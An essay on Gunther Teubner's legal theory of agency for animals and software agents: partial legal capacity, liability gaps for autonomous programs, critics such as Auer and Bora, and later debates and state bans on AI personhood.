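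Rammert's three levels of agency help to describe these differences. At the lowest level, causation, a thing merely brings something about, as a turnstile does when it stops a passenger. At the middle level, contingency, it could have acted otherwise, as when a purchasing program chooses among suppliers. The highest level is intentionality, which we normally ascribe to a buyer who can explain what she wants the goods for. Each system sets its own threshold for agency, so a stock exchange may require only contingency where a criminal court requires intention.

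Teubner himself raises the obvious objection that these systems influence each other's decisions. Political and economic pressure shaped the law of legal persons, as the history of the unions shows. He replies that a system under pressure from another keeps its own requirements and draws new distinctions within them, so the kinds of actor multiply instead of converging. This is plausible for the form that recognition takes, since a union's legal status is not the same as its political power. But the unions eventually got legal status partly because they had power elsewhere. Being an actor in one system can evidently help an entity become one in another, which Latour could fairly count in his favour.

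Law has unusually fine tools for making such distinctions. Teubner lists several: mere interests, partial rights and full rights; limited and full capacity to act; agency, representation and trust; and individual, group and corporate responsibility. A legislature could let an association defend a wetland in planning hearings without giving the wetland power to own land or sign contracts. It could also authorise a program to make purchases without giving it any rights of its own. In the German version, as Augsberg quotes it, Teubner calls this the fragmentation of legal subjectivity and says the law grants highly specialised partial capacities in order to distribute risks precisely.

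### Defence and production

Teubner ends the article by contrasting the purposes that the same flexible legal techniques can serve for animals and electronic agents. Animal rights, he writes, are "basically defensive institutions". Paradoxically, they bring animals into human society to protect them from it. Giving legal status to electronic agents instead creates "aggressive new action centers" that produce things, mainly in the economy and technology, and society has to defend itself against them. His example is automatic trading programs whose reactions threatened another stock-market crash.

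Teubner connects this to Marx and Heidegger's worry about alienation, that relations between people had come to look like relations between things. With electronic agents, he thinks the trouble is that things are becoming members of society. He closes by asking, without answering, whether new constitutional guarantees can counteract "Code", the electronic architecture of the internet, and whether people will bring transactions run by electronic agents back under human control.

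The German version explains the contrast more simply, in a passage Augsberg quotes. In the case of animal rights, humans act as agents and represent the animal's interests. In electronic contracting, computers act as agents for humans, and whoever deployed them benefits. The philosopher Leonard Nelson, whom Augsberg also discusses, argued in 1916 that having interests is enough to make a being a subject of rights, while only a rational agent can have duties. Animals fit the first description well, but a purchasing program has no obvious interests, so there is little reason to give it protective rights.

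However, this reversal is hard to reconcile with Teubner's rule that the actor is the entity represented, not its representative. Under that rule, a seal is an actor when an association sues on its behalf, but when a program buys shares for a bank, the bank is the actor and the program is only its representative. Teubner could answer that the actor is a hybrid of bank and program, as he suggests for electronic contracting. But then society is defending itself against banks that use programs, which is a more familiar task than defending itself against programs.

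Legislators have mostly kept to the familiar approach of attributing an electronic agent's actions to the person who uses it. Nearly every American state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. In 2024 the United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which protects contracts from challenge merely because an automated system made them. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes the system's actions to its user. However, one party cannot rely on an action that the other could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known this. That rule might well prevent a customer who ordered a 2,650-euro notebook for 245 euros from holding the seller to the lower price.

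Courts disagree about the legal status of animals. In 2022, Ecuador's Constitutional Court held in the case of Estrellita, a woolly monkey, that individual wild animals have rights under the constitution's protection of nature. In January 2025, the Supreme Court of Colorado refused to let five zoo elephants challenge their confinement through habeas corpus, the procedure for contesting unlawful detention. The court held that only persons can use habeas corpus and that an elephant is not a person, however sophisticated its mind or social life. That reasoning fits Teubner's view that legal status doesn't follow from inner properties.

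These rules and rulings support the distinction in purpose, since both animal cases were about protecting an animal from human treatment and both statutes help businesses trade. The evidence is much weaker for the idea that law makes both animals and software into actors. Ecuador's court gave animals rights of their own, but software has become economically productive without legal personality, because lawmakers found it enough to bind the people who use it.

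## What became of the argument in the debate on AI personhood?

Teubner doubts that lawmakers can keep imposing obligations only on the people who use software. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), which he condensed for the German legal site Verfassungsblog in 2019, he argues that firms are delegating decisions to programs whose behaviour nobody can foresee. Such a decision may cause harm without any human having made a mistake, and a law that imposes liability only for human mistakes will then leave the victim without compensation. Andreas Matthias had described this "responsibility gap" in 2004.

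In 2017 the European Parliament had already suggested a more drastic remedy. The most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", partly so that someone could pay for the damage they cause. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor report in *AI as Legal Persons* that 156 experts from 14 countries opposed this in an open letter. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson and two co-authors warned that manufacturers could use the robot's legal personality to avoid liability, and Bryson still opposes the idea in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026). Teubner also rejects full personhood. He would give a program only the capacities its role requires, and the firm that uses it would stay liable for what it does, so Bryson's warning has little force against his version.

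### Three risks and three statuses

Teubner's scheme starts from three risks. One of these, the autonomy risk, comes from a single program that makes its own decisions. He would give such a program partial legal capacity, enough to make contracts as a firm's representative and to count as the wrongdoer when the firm is liable.

The association risk arises when people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. Suppose an adviser and a program pass a draft investment plan back and forth until no one can tell who wrote what. Teubner would treat the two as one association. The association would be the party to the contract, and a court would judge their combined conduct. He says nobody has tried this yet.

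The network risk arises when many programs interact and no one can tell which of them caused a loss. For such cases, the law would decree a "risk pool" and make all its compulsory members liable. Curtis Karnow had seen the same difficulty in 1996. According to *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010), he thought courts would be unable to identify a responsible cause among constantly changing programs, and proposed a register of certified and insured ones.

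In *Digital Personhood?*, an English summary from 2018, Teubner explains that the three solutions can coexist, depending on how the software appears in social life. He concludes that all three confer limited legal personhood, even on risk pools. But in the 2019 German version, he says that personification reaches its limits in networks, because there is no longer anything definite to personify. The German version fits his theory better. A pool that exists only because the law defined it around a problem has no description of itself, and nobody deals with it as a counterpart.

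The law also needs to know which programs are autonomous enough for the first status. Teubner's test has three parts:

1. The program has to decide between alternatives.
2. It has to make that decision by optimising several criteria.
3. Its programmer can neither explain the behaviour afterwards nor predict it, and can only correct it after the event.

Teubner's test excludes a ticket machine but includes a purchasing program that weighs price against delivery time and reliability, if its own developers can't explain its choices. He doesn't require consciousness, empathy or even the ability to learn, because he doesn't think compensation should be delayed until programs can correct themselves.

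### A breach of contract with nobody at fault

Suppose a logistics firm promises to keep a customer's vaccines cold and lets a program choose the warehouse. The program picks one that is too warm and the vaccines spoil, even though the firm bought good software and maintained and supervised it properly. On the prevailing German view, as Teubner describes it, software cannot act, so a court has to look for a breach of duty by the firm itself. If the firm can show that it did nothing wrong, the customer bears the loss.

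If an employee had chosen the warehouse carelessly, the firm would be liable. Section 278 of the German civil code makes a firm answer for the fault of the people it uses to perform its contracts, even when the firm itself is blameless. Teubner argues that the firm should not escape liability by giving the same task to a program, so he would treat the program as the firm's helper under this section. Since he thinks that only something with legal capacity can be a helper, he has to give the program limited legal capacity. Programs cannot be careless in the psychological sense, but he points out that private law already relies largely on objective standards of conduct.

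For harm outside contracts, many German authors want strict liability, under which the operator of something dangerous must pay even if no one acted unlawfully. Teubner objects that strict liability deals with machines that malfunction, whereas a program that publishes a damaging statement about somebody may be working exactly as designed. A court must then weigh the interests on both sides to decide whether the decision to publish was unlawful. Strict liability rules also usually exclude purely financial losses.

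### What is new since 2006

Teubner takes his accounts of the corporation, communication and the hybrid largely unchanged from "Rights of Non-humans?". He now describes a program much as he describes the corporation, as a flow of information to which people attribute an identity. Even his autonomy test draws on older ideas, since choosing between alternatives resembles double contingency, and behaviour that the programmer cannot predict resembles Latour's recalcitrance.

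The test is new, as are the risk pools and the use of the liability gap as the main reason for giving software a legal status. In 2006 Teubner treated that status as a danger to society, but in 2018 he treats it as part of the defence, because it makes firms pay for their programs' decisions. The program now makes its own legal declaration in the firm's name, so the representative has become an actor alongside the entity it represents. The scheme does not include animals.

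Teubner continued this work with the legal scholar Anna Beckers. The subtitle of their book *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), *Algorithmic Actants, Hybrids, Crowds*, matches the three statuses of 2018. In 2022 they published an article on whether hybrids of humans and algorithms are "quasi-organisations". A later article, "Emergence and personification: How the law makes non-human entities speak", returns to a wider range of non-humans. It appeared in Portuguese in 2026 as Teubner's *Emergência e personificação*. Its references include works on algorithms and on the rights of rivers and animals, as well as William Ewald's article on the trial of the rats.

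### Auer's objections

Verfassungsblog published several replies to Teubner in the autumn of 2019. They address his 2018 essay, not the 2006 article, but some of the criticisms apply to both. The most critical reply is *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), in which the legal theorist Marietta Auer calls Teubner's insistence on personifying software almost refreshingly anachronistic.

Her first objection is that a thing's being a communicating system does not entail that it should have any legal status. Otherwise, she says, the same would follow for ecosystems and for communities of plants and animals, and if she had to choose she would rather give legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats. Nor does she see why unpredictability should mark the threshold of autonomy, since construction and road traffic also involve technical risks. In private law, autonomy means being able to arrange one's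 own affairs through legal acts such as contracts. (She slightly misreports the test, in which the programmer *can* correct the program afterwards, but her objection doesn't depend on this.)

Auer is right that Teubner's sociology shows only that the law can treat programs as actors, not that it should. Teubner's reasons why it should are the liability gap and equal treatment of programs and human helpers. He had already given both in the post Auer was answering, and she discusses them.

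On the liability gap, she replies that uncompensated accidents are normal. The law awards damages only in exceptional cases and leaves most losses with whoever suffers them, because people would otherwise be afraid to do much at all. This reply seems correct, though limited. If nobody has to pay when lightning destroys the vaccines, the fact that nobody pays when a program spoils them can't in itself be a scandal.

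Equal treatment is the better argument, because section 278 already protects customers from the mistakes of a firm's helpers. Auer answers that liability for helpers makes sense only if the firm can threaten to recover its money from them, and that such a threat has no effect on software. She makes a similar point about representatives. The risk of having to pay personally discourages a human agent from exceeding his authority, but writing the limit into a program's code would be simpler.

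She is convincing about representatives, but less so about helpers. Teubner's scheme makes the firm pay for its software's mistakes, which gives it a strong reason to buy better software. The customer needs the same protection whether or not the firm can discipline whoever chose the warehouse.

But equal treatment doesn't require giving the program a legal status. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor report that an expert group appointed by the European Commission wanted users of autonomous AI to be as accountable as if a human had caused the harm, yet opposed legal personhood for AI. A legislature could amend section 278 to cover software. Teubner's argument that a helper must have legal capacity is based on existing German doctrine, so it loses its force once lawmakers are willing to change that doctrine. Auer expects the law to develop stricter duties of care and new rules on who has to prove what.

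### Bora's friendly amendment

Alfons Bora, whose reply appeared a day after Auer's, finds the scheme very plausible. He points out that the programmer and the operator may each have taken all the care required of them, in which case no one is responsible unless the law attributes the decision to the software.

Bora would prefer to speak of kinds of autonomy instead of degrees, because degrees require a scale, and it is hard to say whether a program that haggles over prices is more or less autonomous than one that drives a car. Teubner would have to change little in his argument, since he already fits each program's capacities to its role, but he would have to give up the idea of a single threshold.

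Bora's other suggestion concerns networks, where Teubner proposes to attribute responsibility to decisions themselves rather than to anyone who makes them. Bora doubts that it makes sense to speak of an action without an actor. He argues that the law needs an "ultimate address" where the search for someone responsible can stop, and that it can construct one if none exists, just as an artist adds the vanishing point that a perspective drawing needs. He would therefore give algorithms the status of addresses, not actors. "Emergence and personification" includes Bora's reply in its reference list but not Auer's.

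### How much influence did the 2006 article have?

The article's influence is easy to overstate because Teubner's name is common in this literature. Augsberg remarked in 2016 that the German version had found comparatively little response. Tom Allen and Robin Widdison were already drawing on Teubner's work in 1996, ten years before the article appeared, when they argued that computers might make contracts as legal persons.

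Koops and colleagues do use the article's argument, giving it two pages in their literature review and trying to fill some of its gaps. Teubner never explains "proto-meaning", for instance, so they suggest as examples a dog that lies down on command and a program that infers from searches for Austen, Eliot and Trollope that its owner likes Victorian novels. They also offer a company and its electronic agents as an example of a hybrid.

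However, they don't accept his conclusion that inner properties are irrelevant. They see no sense in holding programs liable for culpable wrongdoing as long as the programs process symbols without any consciousness of the world. They recommend interpreting existing law flexibly at first, then introducing a limited personhood combined with strict liability, and in the long term perhaps full personhood with "posthuman" rights. The last step would depend on the machine being self-conscious, which is the sort of condition Teubner wanted to remove.

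Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, is closer to Teubner, both in his ideas and professionally. He worked in the same Frankfurt faculty and thanks Teubner for comments. He cites the 2006 article for the view that legal persons come about through attribution, along with three other works, including one by Teubner from 1987. He then builds on that view by dividing legal capacity into taking part in legal relations, such as making a contract, and enjoying the law's protection. Gruber thinks attribution readily explains the first, but he calls it more contentious whether the second, which involves dignity, also depends only on how others see an entity.

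One of Gruber's cases shows how far courts will go with the first part. A woman used her husband's eBay account to offer a "Cartier style" necklace. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice held that he had to be treated as if he had made the offer himself, because he had left his login details in a desk she could open.

Novelli, Floridi and Sartor's history of the debate on AI personhood doesn't mention Teubner's article in its account of the 1990s and 2000s, where one might expect to find it. Teubner then joined them as a fourth author. The version he co-authored, *AI as Legal Persons* (Novelli, Floridi and colleagues, 2024), adds a factor that the earlier abstract lacked, namely whether AI systems actually take part in "socio-digital institutions". Novelli and colleagues kept it in a later version for the *Journal of Law and Society*. The idea that social practice comes before legal status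 has therefore entered the current debate, but partly because Teubner brought it there himself.

### Fictional persons and real ones

The three-author version also reports a study by Nadia Banteka of American court decisions on the personhood of artificial entities. The most common condition for personhood was that a statute provided for it (45%), followed by the entity's ability to sue and be sued (15%). Novelli and colleagues note that the second condition is circular, because being able to sue is a result of legal personhood. The attribution view can explain this circularity, since on that view courts treat as a person whatever the law already treats as one. But another frequent condition was that the entity is made up of individuals, which fits Teubner's argument less well.

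In *People and Persons in Private Law*, Orts wants to keep people and legal persons strictly apart. CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary, *People and Persons* (2026), doubts that AI systems should be legal persons, because a corporation consists at least partly of living people, while an AI system processes what is left of people's past communications. Teubner would deny that a corporation consists even partly of people, since for him it consists of messages. Still, those messages keep coming from people who can be persuaded or replaced, which may be part of why courts are comfortable with corporations as legal persons.

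*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) poses a harder test for the argument, though its bibliography has no entry for Teubner. It distinguishes two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can abolish them. It recognises, but does not create, non-fictional persons, such as human beings, whose rights rest on facts about what they are. Philosophers such as Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have tried to base the status of machines on people's relationships with them. Alexander and colleagues object that anyone who takes this approach must still say which kind of person the machine would be.

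Teubner's view is relational too, so the objection applies to him. He could reply that human persons are also masks that society creates, and that there is only one kind of person. That would explain how anybody comes to be a buyer, a voter or a defendant, but not what the law may take away. A parliament can withdraw a program's authority to order lamps without wronging the program, but withdrawing a human being's legal personality would be a grave injustice. If both statuses are attributions, the difference must come from somewhere else, and the obvious place to look is in the human being.

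The problem hardly affects the 2018 proposals, which give software a plainly fictional status to benefit customers and victims. It matters more for animals, because people who campaign for an elephant's freedom generally think the law should recognise something about the elephant itself. It would also matter for software that had interests of its own. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), by Francis Rhys Ward, raises the question of whether AI systems that are not persons should have legal protections, as animals do.

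Since Teubner wrote, several American states have barred both animals and AI systems from legal personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* traces these laws to an Idaho bill of 2022, which also excluded environmental entities and inanimate objects. Idaho enacted its ban that year, North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Such laws are consistent with Teubner's theory, since a legislature that can attribute personhood can also refuse it, whatever the animal or program is like. The public argument over the early bills was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights and paid little attention to AI, but since 2025 new bills have targeted AI directly.
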